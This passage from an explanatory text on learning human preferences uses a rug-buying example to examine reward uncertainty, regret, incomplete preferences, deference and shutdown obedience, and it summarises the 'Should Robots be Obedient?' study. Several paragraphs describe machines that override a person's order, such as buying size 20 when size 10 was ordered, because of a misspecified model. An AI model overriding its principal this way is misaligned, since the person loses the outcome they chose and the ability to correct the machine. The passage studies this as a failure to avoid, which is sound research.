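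Designers may still have general reasons to expect a reward function to overestimate the options it scores highest. Among many options, the one with the highest estimated value probably ranks first partly because its estimate is too high. If all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10 estimates is too high by 1.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 by 3.2. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. This gives designers a reason to discount high scores that rest on little evidence, but they can do so without assuming a false account of how the person chooses.

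Some deliberate errors, such as assuming a low β or treating a teacher as someone who is simply doing the task, are milder because they mainly weaken the analyst's conclusions. The satisficer model of the rug buyer goes further by rating sizes 5 and 9 as equally good. If a later developer forgets that this was a safety measure, a machine might exchange the customer's size-9 rug for a size-5 one and a refund worth 1 unit, leaving the customer 3 units worse off. The machine would also have no reason to ask which size the customer preferred.

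A developer can avoid this problem by applying the caution when the machine acts instead of when the analyst interprets the choices. The record then keeps the customer's preference for 9 over 5, and the developer can relax the limit on unfamiliar sizes once someone learns what large rugs are worth.

### Keeping several reward functions in play

The main alternative to a deliberate error is to admit uncertainty. Mixing several choice models is not enough, because Bayes' rule shifts weight to whichever model predicts best. After ten visits to the shop, an analyst who started with even odds between the maximiser and satisficer models would give the satisficer model less than 0.002% of the weight. The machine would then extrapolate almost as confidently as if the analyst had left the satisficer model out.

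To protect the customer, the analyst needs reward functions that predict the same purchases but rank the items in the warehouse differently. Suppose the two candidates are "larger is always better" and "size 10 is best". Both predict every purchase from the shop, so no number of visits will change their relative probabilities.

| Rug | Utility if larger is always better | Utility if size 10 is best | Average at even odds | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
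|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A machine that maximises the average rates all sizes from 10 to 20 equally, and will buy size 20 if it assigns the first candidate even slightly more probability. "Act cautiously" is also ambiguous, because guarding against the lowest utility leads to size 10, while guarding against the largest regret leads to size 15. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that protecting absolute value alone is not enough and that systems should guard against regret. Here, guarding against regret would leave the customer 5 units worse off, because size 10 really is best. If they had wanted the largest rug, guarding against the lowest utility would have left them 10 units worse off.

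Asking is better than either if it's easy to do. At even odds, a machine that learned the answer first would get 20 or 10 units, an average of 15, compared with 10 if it acted without asking. A question is therefore worth up to 5 units. It needs to be about sizes the candidates disagree on, since asking the customer to compare sizes 6 and 8 would reveal nothing new.

The machine could also avoid averaging and treat its preferences as incomplete. It would then reject an option only if some other option was better under every candidate. This rules out sizes 3 to 9, which are worse than 10 under both candidates, and leaves sizes 10 to 20 unranked. As with satisficing, something else has to determine the final choice. If the machine picked one of the remaining sizes at random, the customer would get 5 units on average, less than under the satisficer model. Incomplete preferences help when the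 machine responds to an unranked choice by asking or by leaving the decision to the person.

Whether the machine has a reason to do that depends on how reliable it thinks the person is. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth 1 unit with probability p and −1 otherwise. The person knows which it is but judges correctly only with probability r, allowing the action or blocking it accordingly. The average results are

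act without asking: 2p − 1

leave it to the person: p + r − 1

Deferring is better exactly when r is greater than p, so a machine that is certain the action is good never gains by deferring. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a similar result for machines that learn from people's stated preferences. The machine stays under the person's supervision if the person is perfectly rational, but if their rationality is limited, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about their utility. A model that outputs a single best estimate doesn't meet that condition.

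Benavoli and colleagues also show that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare makes them look less rational than they are. Someone repeatedly given the same two options may pick differently each time, and the machine will treat the reversals as mistakes. Suppose a person's judgement is 95% reliable, but forced choices make it look 70% reliable. A machine that is 80% sure of its action will go ahead, because it estimates an average gain of 0.6 units from acting and 0.5 from deferring. The true average gain from deferring is 0.75. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would remove this source of error.

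Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement for shutdown orders, in which the machine ranks obedience above every other consideration. No amount of inferred reward from finishing the task can outweigh obedience, so an error in the rest of the reward function doesn't affect whether the machine shuts down when ordered to.

### When every candidate is wrong

Uncertainty protects the person only if the candidates include something close to the truth. Suppose the analyst's two candidates are "larger is always better" and "size 15 is best". A machine that guards against the worst case buys size 15, which is really worth 5. It also has no reason to ask whether the customer would prefer size 10, because both candidates rank 15 higher.

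*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies which errors make a robot defer too little and which make it defer too much. In the paper's model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses each order as evidence about the person's reward function, then either obeys or takes the action it estimates is better. The reward is a weighted sum of features of each action, and the person chooses orders by softmax.

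If its models are correct, a robot that acts on the posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and sometimes better. Always obeying is best when the person always gives the best order. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding orders, but the longer it takes to learn when to do so.

A robot that acts on the maximum-likelihood weights makes the same decisions whatever β it assumes, even when it has seen only a few orders, as long as the weights can take any size. A robot that acts on the posterior mean may decide differently depending on β, because β determines how much the orders count relative to its prior. So although acting on the posterior mean is optimal when the model is correct, it can be more fragile when the model is wrong.

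Maximum likelihood also makes the robot more obedient at the start. The robot follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, provided any limit on the size of the weights is high enough. No other robot that acts on a single estimate of the weights is more obedient to that order.

Errors in the list of features have a much larger effect. Milli and colleagues simulated a person who cared about ten features and chose among ten actions. When the robot's model lacked some of the features, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than one with the correct model, so it lost some of the benefit of overriding the person's mistakes. It still did better than an always-obedient robot, and it eventually learned to ignore the extra features.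 Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

The rug example shows why a missing feature leads to disobedience. Suppose the customer visits the warehouse and orders size 10 from a choice of 3, 10 and 20. If the machine's only feature is size, a positive weight makes 20 the best choice and a negative weight makes 3 the best. No weight makes 10 the single best choice, so the machine treats the order as a mistake. If it has learned at the shop that larger is better, it buys size 20. Adding the square of the size as a second feature lets the machine represent a preference for a middle size and so account for the order.

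A robot can use this kind of failure to detect that features are missing. In Milli and colleagues' method, the robot obeys during a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if that order were its only evidence. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check, so if the robot often fails, it keeps obeying instead of acting on its own estimates. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

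The test can only detect a missing feature that affects the orders during the trial. If the trial is in the local shop, the customer orders the largest rug every time. A positive weight on size explains each order, so the machine passes. When the customer later goes to the warehouse and orders size 10, the machine will override them and buy size 20.
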